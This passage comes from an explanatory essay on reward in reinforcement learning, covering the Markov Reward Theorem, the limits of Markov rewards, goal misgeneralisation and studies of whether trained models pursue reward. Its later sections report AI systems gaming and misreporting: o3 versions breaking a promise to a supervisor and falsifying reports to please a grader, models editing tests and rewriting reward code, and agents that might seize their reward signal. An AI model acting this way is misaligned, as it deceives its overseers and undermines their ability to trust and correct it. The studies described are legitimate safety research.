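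where ~ means "exactly as good as". In terms of utility, this is the same as

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

Putting the same step in front of two histories may therefore weaken the preference between them, but it can't reverse it. If γ(t) is 1, both sides of the axiom are fair coin tosses, and the axiom requires indifference about which of the two histories follows step t.

For example, suppose γ is 0.9. Let A be the single step east from C, worth 1, and B the single step north from C, worth 0. Let t be the step south from N, also worth 0. The two weights are about 0.526 and 0.474. The left side is worth 0.526 × 0.9 ≈ 0.474, and the right side is worth the same, 0.474 × 1.

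Bowling and colleagues' Markov Reward Theorem states that a preference relation satisfies all five axioms if and only if it ranks distributions by the expected value of a utility u that is 0 for the empty history and obeys

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

for some reward function r and discount function γ, for every step t and history h.

The proof starts with the utility function that the first four axioms provide, shifted so that the empty history has utility 0. Let r(t) be the utility of a history that consists of step t alone. Applying the fifth axiom with A as the history h and B as the empty history, then multiplying by 1 + γ(t), gives u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). Applying this equation to each step of h in turn makes the utility a discounted sum of rewards. For the converse, substituting the equation into both sides of the fifth axiom shows that they are equal. The authors also wrote the theorem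 in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

The reward function is unique except for its scale. Adding a constant to every reward changes the ranking of finite histories, even though, as noted earlier, it often doesn't change which policy is best. For example, two steps that earn nothing are worth the same as one such step. With γ at 0.9, if we add 1 to every reward, the two steps are worth 1.9 and the single step is worth 1.

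*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) had used a simpler condition, memorylessness: A ≿ B if and only if t·A ≿ t·B. Bowling and colleagues showed that, given the other four axioms, memorylessness is equivalent to temporal γ-indifference if γ(t) may be any positive number. Memorylessness is an easy test to apply to a proposed goal, which fails if the past changes the ranking of what could come next.

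The theorem also leads to Bowling and colleagues' algorithm for constructing rewards. It sorts a list of short histories by preference and then finds, for each one, the mix of the best and worst histories that is equally good. If a step is worth 0.5 when it happens once and 0.95 when it happens twice in a row, its discount must be 0.9, since 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95.

### The agent's goals and the designer's goals

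So far the preferences have been about the agent's own observations and actions. Bowling and colleagues call these subjective goals, and the agent can compute the reward itself. Objective goals belong to a designer, who has preferences over histories of their own observations and sends the agent a reward at each step. "Objective" here means only that the goal comes from outside the agent. The theorem also holds for these goals, with the designer's observations in place of the agent's.

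The difference matters when the designer can see more than the agent. An agent whose only sensor counts open sides can't tell E from W, so no function of its latest observation and action gives 1 for staying in E and 0 for staying in W. A designer who can see the whole world can still send a reward of 1 for every step that ends in E.

The designer's observations can also include a record of the past, such as whether the agent has visited N. A goal that depends on this visit needs a reward with memory if the state contains only the agent's position, but a Markov reward is enough if the state also contains the record. The agent also needs access to the record, or it can't tell which action now serves the goal.

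The theorem guarantees only that a suitable reward function exists. A designer may still write down a proxy reward that differs from it.

### What counts as expressing a goal

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that a goal is almost trivial to express as a reward if it is just one policy with a fixed action in each state. The designer can give 0 for the prescribed action and −1 for any other. But the designer must then know the right action in every state, which leaves the agent nothing to discover. A goal defined this way also doesn't rank the imperfect policies that training is likely to produce in a complex environment. Skalse and Abate therefore require a reward function to rank all policies correctly.

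In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues considered three ways to specify a task for an agent: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. They also found efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward function or establish that none exists. When they sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, some sets were inexpressible under nearly all the conditions they tried. The share of inexpressible sets tended to grow as the acceptable policies became less alike.

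### Behaviour in states the agent never reaches

In one example, which Abel and colleagues call a steady-state case, the designer cares about what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. Suppose the agent starts in E in the five-cell world and always stays there. The designer accepts only a policy that would go south from N, and rejects one that would stay in N. Both policies produce the same history, so they have the same return under every reward function.

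Bowling and colleagues reply that this isn't a goal in their sense, because they assume that policies matter only through the histories they produce. A designer might reasonably make the demand out of worry that someone will push the agent into N, but then the description of the environment should include that possibility. If one run in a hundred starts in N, the original reward for being in E favours the policy that goes south.

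Skalse and Abate describe a kind of goal that is harder to express, which they call modal because it concerns what is possible. An example is "you should always be able to return to the start state", which an agent can satisfy without ever going back. In any one environment, the designer can penalise every state that has no way back. But no ordinary reward function expresses a modal goal in every environment, unless the goal's dependence on what is possible makes no real difference. In the five-cell world with C as the start, no cell needs a penalty, but W would need one if a one-way door let the agent enter it but not leave.

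Listing such states by hand requires detailed knowledge of the environment, which reinforcement learning is supposed to make unnecessary. Skalse and Abate sketch an alternative in which the agent learns how well it could return to the start from each state, and its reward depends on that estimate.

### When the right action depends on the past

Now suppose an agent moves back and forth between two rooms and can take action a₁ or a₂ in each. The designer accepts only two policies, a₁ in the first room and a₂ in the second, or a₂ in the first and a₁ in the second. No Markov reward can make only these two policies optimal. If both are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each room, so taking the same action in both rooms is optimal too. Abel and colleagues call this an entailment case. The instruction "always move in the same direction" on a grid can't be expressed for the same reason.

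The goal fails the test of memorylessness because the better action in the second room depends on the action taken in the first. It is a₂ after a₁, and a₁ after a₂. The designer can solve this by including the agent's previous action in the state and giving a reward of 1 for each action that differs from the one before. Whichever action the agent starts with, it will then stick to one action in each room. Researchers sometimes attach a small automaton, called a reward machine, to track such conditions.

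Markov rewards can also express more goals if acceptable policies are allowed to have different returns. Suppose the designer accepts every policy except taking a₂ in both rooms. No Markov reward makes the three acceptable policies equally good and the fourth worse, but a reward of −1 for each a₂ gives the fourth the lowest return.

### Goals that call for random behaviour

Skalse and Abate show that no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy. The expected reward of a random policy is an average over the moves it chooses from, so it can't exceed that of the best move. If the even mix is optimal, then always playing rock is optimal too. The independence axiom also rules out this goal, because it implies that a mix can't be better than every option in it.

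Memory helps only if the designer cares about how often each move occurs. If the state records how many times the agent has played each move, a reward of 1 for choosing a least-used move keeps the counts nearly equal. But the agent can earn this reward by playing rock, paper and scissors in a fixed order, which an opponent could easily exploit.

One could also argue that the real goal is to win, and that random play is only a means to it. The difficulty is then in modelling the opponent. Random play protects the agent from an opponent who can work out its policy, but the environment in a Markov decision process responds to the agent's actions, not to the probabilities with which the agent chooses them.

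*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) proposes a change to the axioms instead. It applies independence to randomness in the environment but not to the agent's own random choices. This makes room for a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random a policy is:

H(π) = −Σ πₐ ln πₐ

In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move with equal probability has an entropy of ln 3, or about 1.10, while always playing rock has an entropy of 0. If all three moves earn the same reward, adding an entropy bonus makes the even mix the only optimum. However, the bonus depends on the policy's probabilities rather than on the move the agent makes, so it isn't a Markov reward. Objectives that depend on a policy's whole visitation distribution raise a similar problem.

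### Constraints on an average

A delivery company might want the fastest deliveries it can get while keeping average fuel use within a budget. In general terms, the agent should maximise the expected value of one reward, r₁, while the expected value of another, r₂, is not negative. Consider three options and two mixes of them:

| Option | Expected r₁ | Expected r₂ | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
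| X | 1 | 0 | met |
| Y | 5 | −1 | broken |
| Z | 0 | 1 | met |
| Even mix of X and Z | 0.5 | 0.5 | met |
| Even mix of Y and Z | 2.5 | 0 | met |

X is better than Y, because Y breaks the constraint. But the even mix of Y and Z is better than the even mix of X and Z, so independence fails. Continuity fails too. A fourth option, with an expected r₁ of 3 and an expected r₂ of 0, is better than X. But mixing in any amount of Y, however small, breaks the constraint and makes the mix worse than X, so no mix of the two is exactly as good as X. Bowling and colleagues give similar examples for both axioms.

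The designer might try to build the constraint into the reward by using r₁ + λr₂. With a weight λ of 2.5, Y and Z both score 2.5 and X scores 1, so the even mix of Y and Z is optimal, but so is Y alone, which breaks the constraint. Y alone is best at any lower weight, and Z alone at any higher one. Skalse and Abate proved that, apart from degenerate cases, no single Markov reward ranks policies the way such a constraint does.

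This goal may be incoherent, because someone with these preferences would agree to toss a coin between Y and Z, then want to switch to X if the coin picked Y. The company can answer that its budget covers the whole fleet, so it doesn't matter if one van uses too much fuel. Its goal is then about the fleet's history, and a utility function for that history can include a large penalty for exceeding the budget. Alternatively, the designer can keep the two rewards separate and use an algorithm built for constraints.

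### Risk

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1, decided by a fair coin toss, and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Its goal is to maximise the mean of its total reward minus three times the variance. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its score is 0.75. If it chooses the opposite of the first reward, its total is always 1 and its score is 1. The best choice therefore depends on the first reward, which is not an input to a Markov policy.

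Bowling and colleagues, who describe a case of this kind, attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and suggest adding memory to the state. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, say instead that independence rules out risk-sensitive goals. A variance penalty also violates independence. A guaranteed total of 1 scores 1, which is more than the 0.75 scored by an even chance of 1 or 2. Mixing each equally with a guaranteed total of 2 reverses the order. The first becomes an even chance of 1 or 2, which scores 0.75, and the second becomes a one-in-four chance of 1 and a three-in-four chance of 2, which scores about 1.19.

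Adding memory is only a partial solution. If the state includes the first reward, a Markov reward can make it optimal to choose the opposite. But even then, no Markov reward ranks all policies by their mean return minus three times its variance.

Some forms of risk aversion are compatible with independence. Economists usually represent risk aversion with a utility function that rises more slowly as the total grows, and this satisfies the first four axioms. Skalse and Abate asked whether a designer can turn an ordinary reward function into a risk-averse one. They proved that if two reward functions share a fixed discount factor of at least 0.5 and rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, then one return is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. Replacing one of these reward functions with the other therefore can't add the curvature that risk aversion requires.

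A discount that varies from step to step lets a sum of rewards express some risk-averse goals. Suppose every reward is 0 or 1, and the utility of an undiscounted total G is 1 − 2⁻ᴳ. Totals of 1, 2 and 3 are then worth 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. The designer can express this by replacing each reward of 1 with 0.5 and halving the weight of all later rewards. The agent then prefers a certain total of 1, worth 0.5, to an even chance of 0 or 2, worth 0.375.

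Most other risk-averse utilities, such as the square root of the total reward, require the state to include the total so far. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) cites recent work on agents whose state is extended in this way. These agents can pursue goals such as keeping the return within a range.

### Several objectives

Many goals involve trade-offs. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, a driverless taxi should be safe, punctual and energy-efficient. Skalse and Abate considered rules that rank policies by their expected returns on several rewards. They proved that a single Markov reward can reproduce such a ranking only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. This excludes, for example, the rule that ranks each policy by the lowest of its expected returns.

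Vamplew and colleagues make the limits of weighted sums a main argument against "reward is enough". Suppose three options score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. If the weights add up to 1, the compromise (4, 4) always gets a weighted sum of 4 and at least one of the other options gets 5 or more, so no weighted sum will select the compromise, although many people would.

However, tossing a coin between the two extremes gives an average of (5, 5), which is better than the compromise on both objectives. Anyone who still prefers the compromise must care about the balance within each run. For example, their utility for a run might be the smaller of its two totals, which makes the compromise worth 4 and the coin toss 0. This utility satisfies the first four axioms and fails only the fifth, so a single Markov reward can express it if the state includes both running totals. The argument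 therefore shows that a weighted sum of the two objectives can't represent this goal, but it doesn't rule out representing the goal with a single number.

Vamplew and colleagues' other mathematical example is harder to answer. In a lexicographic goal, one objective has absolute priority. A taxi with such a goal would compare routes by safety first and use speed only to break ties. This violates continuity, because even a tiny chance of being less safe outweighs any gain in speed, and adding memory doesn't help. One can reply that hardly anyone has such a goal, since a taxi that put safety strictly first would never set off if driving carried any risk. A designer who wants strict priorities can use several rewards and a specialised algorithm, though this is less convenient. Abel and Ho list lexicographic goals as more expressive than Markov rewards but unsuited to dynamic programming, the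 step-by-step method that the Bellman equation makes possible.

Vamplew and colleagues also use biology to argue that a single number is inadequate as a reward. Animals have separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and avoiding pain, whose relative importance changes with circumstances. Food, for example, is worth more to a hungry animal. But a Markov reward can depend on the state, and the state can include how hungry the animal is, so changing priorities don't show that a single number is inadequate. The evidence is more relevant to how brains work than to what a reward function can express.

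Some of Vamplew and colleagues' practical arguments for using several rewards don't depend on the reward hypothesis, and they hold even when one reward would be enough to express the goal. An agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when people change their priorities, and it can explain which trade-off led to a decision. Vamplew and colleagues also warn that an agent that maximises one simple reward without limit, like the pebble collector, could be dangerous.

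### Values that nobody can compare

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* includes an objection to completeness, the first of the axioms. Drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan suggest that some values, such as happiness and justice, may not be comparable. The same might be true of concrete experiences, such as walking on the beach and eating breakfast. If so, a person may have no preference between two options without being indifferent between them.

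If you were indifferent between the walk and the breakfast, slightly better weather would be enough to make you choose the walk. If you couldn't compare them, slightly better weather might still leave you unable to choose. Completeness and the other axioms rule out this second response.

An agent has to do something, but its choice doesn't always reveal a preference, because a person can pick one of two incomparable options without judging it to be at least as good as the other. If goals can include incomparable values, the reward hypothesis is false as a claim about all goals. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan recommend that researchers be aware of what the axioms exclude and open to other ways of describing goals, but they don't argue for abandoning rewards.

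One such way is to use several reward functions and rank one policy above another only if all of them agree. This lets the designer leave some policies unranked, but it doesn't tell the agent what to do when the reward functions disagree. Vamplew and colleagues propose that if an agent is too uncertain about which trade-off people would want, it should, where possible, leave the decision to the people responsible or shut down safely.

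## Whether a trained agent pursues its reward

Even if a reward function expresses the designer's goal exactly, and an agent trained on it earns nearly the highest possible return, the agent may not be trying to earn reward. It may be pursuing a different goal that happened to earn reward during training, and nobody will notice until the agent is in a situation where pursuing that goal no longer earns high reward.

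### Three meanings of "what the agent optimises"

People who say that an agent "pursues its reward" may mean that the training algorithm increases the reward, that the resulting behaviour earns a lot of it, or that the trained policy itself aims at it. REINFORCE, the policy-gradient method described earlier, fits the first meaning because it changes a policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected return. The resulting behaviour may score well or badly. A policy's aim is whatever it would keep steering towards if circumstances changed, and a high score in training doesn't show what that is.

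An agent trained this way in the five-cell world would keep heading for E even if someone switched off the reward and the updates. Its preference for going east from C is high because going east earned a reward during training, but none of its preferences represents reward. The algorithm increased the return and the agent's behaviour earned it. However, if the policy has a goal, that goal is to reach E.

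### Turner's argument

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not, in general, what trained agents optimise. He was writing mainly about neural networks trained with policy-gradient methods. His argument has five steps:

1. Reward affects a policy only through the learning update, which makes the actions that led to the reward more likely in similar situations.
2. In a neural network, the update does this by strengthening the computations that produced those actions.
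3. When an agent first earns rewards, those computations are about the things it is dealing with, not about reward.
4. Training therefore builds a policy that steers towards those things.
5. If the agent later learns how its reward is produced, it will judge any plan to seize the reward by the aims it already has, and these usually count against the plan.

Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the robot's computations for recognising rubbish and picking it up. Suppose the robot later works out what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, the update would make it more likely to do so again, and it would spend less time on rubbish. A robot that cares about binning rubbish and understands this has a reason not to press the button. It might still want to control the button to stop anyone from changing its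 aims, as one of Turner's colleagues pointed out.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. Turner defended it by arguing that, before training, a robot working in a blue room is no more likely to think about reward than to think "if I put this away, the wall will be blue". If thoughts about reward did occur and led to rewarded actions, the update would strengthen them too, and the agent would gradually come to care about reward. Turner accepts that this happens in some people, who come to value the pleasure of eating pizza as well as the pizza.

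He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it earns a lot of reward and would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. A person who would take the pleasure of pizza without the pizza fits this description. The definition concerns only choices, so an agent can meet it without representing reward internally.

Turner separately claimed that a reward function is not best read as a statement of what is good. Potential-based shaping supports this claim, because a designer can add shaping rewards for reaching a particular state without caring whether the agent is there.

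### Two arguments for the opposite view

Mathematicians have proved that some learning algorithms converge on the policy with the highest return, which seems to imply that a trained agent will take control of its reward if it can. In the version of the five-cell world with a switch in W, staying in W for one step makes every later step earn 2. A Q-learner that keeps trying every action in every cell will eventually find the switch and learn to use it.

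But the proofs require this kind of exploration. Suppose a policy-gradient agent already goes east from C 99 times in 100 and chooses equally among its other four actions the rest of the time. It then goes west once in 400 runs. If it knows nothing about W and picks each action there with equal probability, its chance of going west and then immediately turning on the switch is about 1 in 2,000 per run. Training may well end before that happens. Turner adds that an agent in the physical world that tried every action would soon destroy itself, so the theorems don't describe real agents. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* applies the same point to motives, arguing that exploration determines which motives the reward function evaluates.

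The other argument is that training selects policies for high reward, so the selected policies must want reward. Turner replies that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet few people have that as their goal. Selection for reward also selects for everything that accompanies reward in training. If the agent earns reward only by reaching a certain object, and nothing else around is red, then training selects equally for wanting reward, wanting the object and wanting red things. This reply shows that selection for reward is not enough to conclude that the agent wants reward, but it doesn't show that wanting reward is unlikely.

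### Agents that plan with a reward function

Turner's argument is weakest for agents that search for the plan with the highest predicted reward. One such agent is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and that no real computer could run. Turner agrees that AIXI would take control of its own reward, but he thinks this has little bearing on systems people can build.

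In the world with the switch, a planner with an accurate model can work out that turning on the switch yields more reward than going to E. It goes to W on its first run, even though it has never been rewarded for going there. If the planner instead learned its model before anyone installed the switch, the model predicts a reward of 1 in E and 0 elsewhere, so the planner goes to E. It is pursuing reward as its model describes it, and the model leaves out the machinery that produces the reward.

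A comment on *Physics of RL*, an online essay about how training selects for motives, distinguishes whether an AI system plans ahead from whether it treats the process that produces its reward as something it can change. Its example is a health assistant whose reward is based on its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. An assistant that plans ahead but treats the reward process as fixed might force the user to exercise all day. One that treats the process as changeable might set its own reward to the maximum and ignore the user's health.

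The designer also does not have to build in planning. If a neural network happens to plan how to get reward and the plans succeed, a policy-gradient update strengthens that planning, as it would any other useful computation.

### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) rewarded an agent for collecting the coin and trained it on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it ran past the coin to the end of the level. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a famous case of the right behaviour for the wrong reason, in which the agent learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin.

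In goal misgeneralisation, an agent's abilities carry over to new surroundings, but it uses them to pursue a goal that coincided with the rewarded one only during training. Specification gaming has a different cause, which is that the reward function itself rewards something the designer didn't want. The CoinRun agent's failure was goal misgeneralisation, not specification gaming, because the agent was rewarded for reaching the coin, as the designers intended.

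A small calculation shows how training can give an agent the wrong goal. In it, the five-cell world has a coin in one of its outer cells. Each run starts at C and lasts one step, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if it reaches the coin. Its preference for an action is a habit number for that action plus a coin number, which counts only if the action leads to the coin. All of these numbers start at 0.

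During training the coin is always in E. Whenever the agent goes east and earns a reward of 1, REINFORCE raises the habit number for east and the coin number by the same amount, because they contributed equally to the choice. The habit numbers for the other four actions each fall by a quarter of that amount. Suppose training stops when the habit number for east and the coin number are both 2 and the other habit numbers are −0.5. The preference for east is then 2 + 2 = 4, and the agent goes east with probability 0.96.

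The designer then moves the coin to W. East still has its habit number of 2, while west has −0.5 + 2 = 1.5. The agent goes east with probability 0.54 and west with probability 0.33, so it is more likely to move away from the coin than towards it. More training of the same kind would make this worse: if the two numbers were 8 instead of 2, the agent would favour east over west by about seven to one.

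If the coin had appeared in all four outer cells equally often, no direction would have gained a lasting advantage, but the coin number would have kept rising. So varied training can fix this fault if the designer thinks of the right variation.

A neural network doesn't usually divide the credit so evenly between possible goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on over 100 different sequences of one or more tasks and observed them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drive how the agents generalise.

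### Language models already know about reward

Unlike a new CoinRun agent, a large language model already has a concept of reward when its reinforcement learning starts, because it was trained on text about reinforcement learning, graders and test scores. Turner's third step therefore fails for language models, and he later withdrew that part of the argument. A model may reason about what its grader will reward from the start of reinforcement learning, and if such reasoning leads to high scores, training can strengthen it.

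Turner now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022, partly because of the models' prior knowledge and partly because a model might imitate the many texts that portray clever AI systems as obsessed with reward. He also thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a language model prioritise reward. But he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimiser by itself. He would accept that he was wrong if a model chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time in varied settings and tried to influence the reward signal directly.

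A model that writes the expected answers into its code to pass a test has found an unintended solution, which is called specification gaming. By Turner's standard it isn't a reward optimiser, and it may not be pursuing the score itself. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues tested for behaviour closer to reward optimisation. They trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. The model rewrote that code in well under 1% of trials. The low rate fits Turner's prediction, although a model can pursue a high score without tampering with its grader.

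Højmark and colleagues found signs that recent models reason about their graders. In one transcript, the user asked for an odd number, but the prompt also contained data showing that a grader rewarded even ones. The model, an unfinished version of OpenAI's o3, gave an even number. The researchers picked this transcript because it was striking. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned explicitly about a grader in 30–32% of transcripts.

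A model's written reasoning is weak evidence for or against the claim that it pursues reward. A model that writes "to get a high reward" may only mean "to do well", or may be imitating what it has read about AI. A model can also act on beliefs about the grader without mentioning them. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training runs, even though neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading.

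### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues change a model's beliefs about the grader and observe whether its behaviour changes, so they don't have to rely on what the model writes. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a program that computes rewards in training, an evaluator in a test, or a monitor after release. Unlike Turner's definition, this one requires the model to represent its grader but doesn't require the model to prefer reward to the task.

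To change the models' beliefs, the researchers trained them further on invented documents such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. The documents described what various people and programs preferred, but never how AI models behaved, so that the models couldn't copy an example. Each set of beliefs took about 4,600 documents. If the researchers had instead stated the grader's preference in the prompt, the models might not have believed it, or might have recognised a test. OpenAI's gpt-5.5, for example, treated such a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and followed the user.

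Changing beliefs about the grader alone gave misleading results. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain style of code, it may conclude that users like it too and adopt the style for their sake. The documents therefore always set the grader against someone else. One copy of the model learned that the grader wanted style f and users wanted the opposite, and the other copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

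(rate of f when the grader wants f and users don't) − (rate of f when users want f and the grader doesn't)

A positive result means that the model follows the grader's preference when it conflicts with another. In most of the tests, f was a choice of programming style, such as using single or double quotation marks. The tests set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and, for comparison, invented European laws.

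To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, it did so for two of the versions, but the one trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this mainly to weak training of that version, since the original model already favoured the grader.

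### Broken promises

The main experiment used four versions of o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. Across 14 programming tests, later versions sided more with the grader against each of its rivals. When the documents described a conflict between two rivals, the results changed much less between versions, so the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to everyone's wishes.

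Højmark and colleagues then gave the model a moral choice. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found that it couldn't finish its programming task without it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

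| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

If the late version had pursued only task completion, it would have broken its promise equally often in both columns. If it had prioritized its developer's wishes, the two figures would have been reversed. In a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator, the difference was again small for the early version and large for the late one.

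The late version also broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task changed its behaviour little. Its behaviour did change when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate, probably because all of them drew attention to promises and honesty.

### Reward hacking and an attempt to repeat the result

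Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, had separately trained a version of gpt-oss-120b on programming tasks that rewarded only passing the tests, and the model learned to edit the tests. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to this model and the original, using the choice between two ways of building a list in code. Averaged over the three rivals, the shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the test-editing model. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the model had learned something more general than how to edit them.

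The same kind of training had a much weaker effect on Kimi K2.5, another open model, raising the shift from 2 to 15 points. Redwood Research had already noticed that Kimi K2.5 developed reward-seeking less readily during training.

The evidence about ordinary reinforcement learning comes from one run of one family of models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Training may have affected Olmo differently, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs enough to affect its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get the documents to work, and they warn that this makes a negative result on a new model hard to interpret. The failed replication is a reason not to generalise from o3 to every model, but it doesn't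 undermine the comparison between the early and late versions of o3.

### Reward as an end or as a means

A model that follows its grader because it values approval for its own sake is a terminal reward-seeker. One that has a different goal, and follows the grader to avoid being retrained or to gain influence later, is an instrumental reward-seeker. Højmark and colleagues' test can't distinguish the two, because both change their behaviour when their beliefs about the grader change and so get a high score.

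The difference matters when supervision ends, although the developer's wishes would not guide either model. An instrumental reward-seeker would pursue its own goal, because it has no reason to please a grader that can no longer affect anything it cares about. A terminal reward-seeker might look for another source of approval or try to take over the process that grants it.

For the same reason, the figures for o3 don't refute Turner's prediction. They show that a model's honesty can depend on what it believes the grader rewards. His prediction concerns models that choose reward over the task and interfere with the reward signal, and a model that breaks a promise to finish some programming does neither. The request for an odd number is closer to what he predicted, because the model gave up the task to please a grader, but a single hand-picked transcript can't show what a model reliably does.

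### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Moving the coin around during training exposes an agent that has only learned to go east, but this may not work on a reward-seeker. A model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards will go to the coin wherever the designer puts it, so it will score well and training won't correct it. Varied training may even make reward-seeking more likely, and *Physics of RL* explains how with a simple mathematical model.

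The model divides training runs into two kinds. In some, the language model reasons about what will be rewarded and acts on it. In the rest, it uses habits that suit the particular task. Let p be the probability of reward-seeking, s the average reward when the model seeks reward, and l the average reward when it relies on local habits. The expected reward in one environment is

R = p s + (1 − p) l

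Both skills improve with use, and either could eventually earn the maximum reward, so success never requires reward-seeking. What matters is which one gets ahead. Under the policy-gradient rule, the log-odds of reward-seeking, ln(p/(1 − p)), change at a rate proportional to

p (1 − p) (s − l)

Reward-seeking becomes more common as long as it earns more than local habits do. But if p is tiny, it spreads very slowly because the model so rarely tries it. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls a similar pattern "rich-get-richer". In a single environment, a rare tendency to seek reward will often fail to spread, because the model nearly always practises local habits instead, and they improve until they earn as much.

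Adding environments changes the outcome if reward-seeking transfers between them and local habits don't. Reasoning about what a grader wants can help with both mazes and sonnets, while a trick for mazes is no help with a sonnet. Suppose that s exceeds l by 0.5 for the first 40 rounds of training, after which local habits have caught up and the two are equal. With a learning rate of 1, one environment contributes a total push of 0.5 × 40 = 20. If reward-seeking transfers perfectly, N environments contribute 20N. Solving the equation gives the number of environments needed for reward-seeking to take over more than half of the runs:

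| Initial probability of reward-seeking | Environments needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 |
| 1% | 6 |
| 0.1% | 51 |
| 0.01% | 501 |

Making reward-seeking ten times rarer at the start raises the required number about tenfold. *Physics of RL* finds a similar relationship, roughly a straight line on log-log axes. The relationship also appears in its simulations of varied environments, provided that reward-seeking has an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills.

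The effect doesn't depend on the extra training that comes with adding environments in this calculation. If a fixed amount of training is spread over N environments, each local habit gets 1/N of the practice and takes N times as long to catch up. Reward-seeking benefits from practice in all of them, so the total push is still 20N if the training lasts long enough.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. *Physics of RL* describes several of them as unrealistic, including the strict division into two kinds of run and the assumption that getting better at a task by habit doesn't help a reward-seeker with the same task. It is also unclear whether reward-seeking earns more reward at the start. A model that reasons about what the grader will reward must still be able to solve the maze, and if that is most of the difficulty, the extra reasoning may not be worthwhile.

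Another objection, from a reader of the essay, is that arithmetic also transfers well between tasks and isn't reward-seeking. The model explains why varied training favours general strategies over narrow ones. Whether reward-seeking does better than other general strategies, such as working out what the user wants, depends on how often the grader rewards something the user doesn't want. The test-editing version of gpt-oss-120b was trained in an environment where this happened constantly.

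Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motives that fit the training process as well as any motive can, and that it has no special advantage over the others. Redwood considers it far from certain that such motives will arise. Developers can make them less likely through inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that behaviour they would otherwise object to is acceptable there. A model that only wants to follow instructions can then score as well as one that wants to please the grader. Current models do unintended things to score well, such as training on the test data or playing down problems. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes this behaviour as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking.

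Deciding between these accounts requires measuring how fast each trait spreads and why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for this, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it on several models and training set-ups.

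## Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

Extrinsic reward is given for the task itself, and intrinsic reward is given for things that aren't part of the task, such as visiting unfamiliar places. Designers add intrinsic reward on purpose, but a trained agent can also end up accidentally pursuing something other than its designer's goal.

The terms come from psychology. In 1950 Harry Harlow described rhesus monkeys that worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without getting anything for solving them. He argued that the monkeys must have an intrinsic drive to manipulate things. The distinction is harder to draw in a learning program, where every reward is just a number.

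### Inside or outside the body

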